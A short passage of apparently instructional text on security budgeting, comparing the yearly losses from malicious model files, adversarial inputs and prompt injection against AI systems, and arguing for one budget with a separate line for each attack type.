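| Malicious model files | $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 |
| Adversarial inputs | $300,000 | 10% | $270,000 |
| Prompt injection | $400,000 | 70% | $120,000 |

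Tighter permissions save $360,000 a year, far more than the file scanner does. They also reduce the scanner's value. If it still catches 80% of what remains, it saves only $40,000 a year, less than its $60,000 price. Two managers with separate budgets could each make a purchase that is sensible on its own and together waste $20,000 a year.

This supports keeping one budget with a separate line for each type of attack. Adversarial inputs cause 61% of the remaining $440,000 in losses, and permissions hardly affect them, so the company would do better to spend its next dollar on the classifier. A manager who recorded only a total for "AI attacks" would see it fall by almost half and might reasonably spend more on permissions instead.
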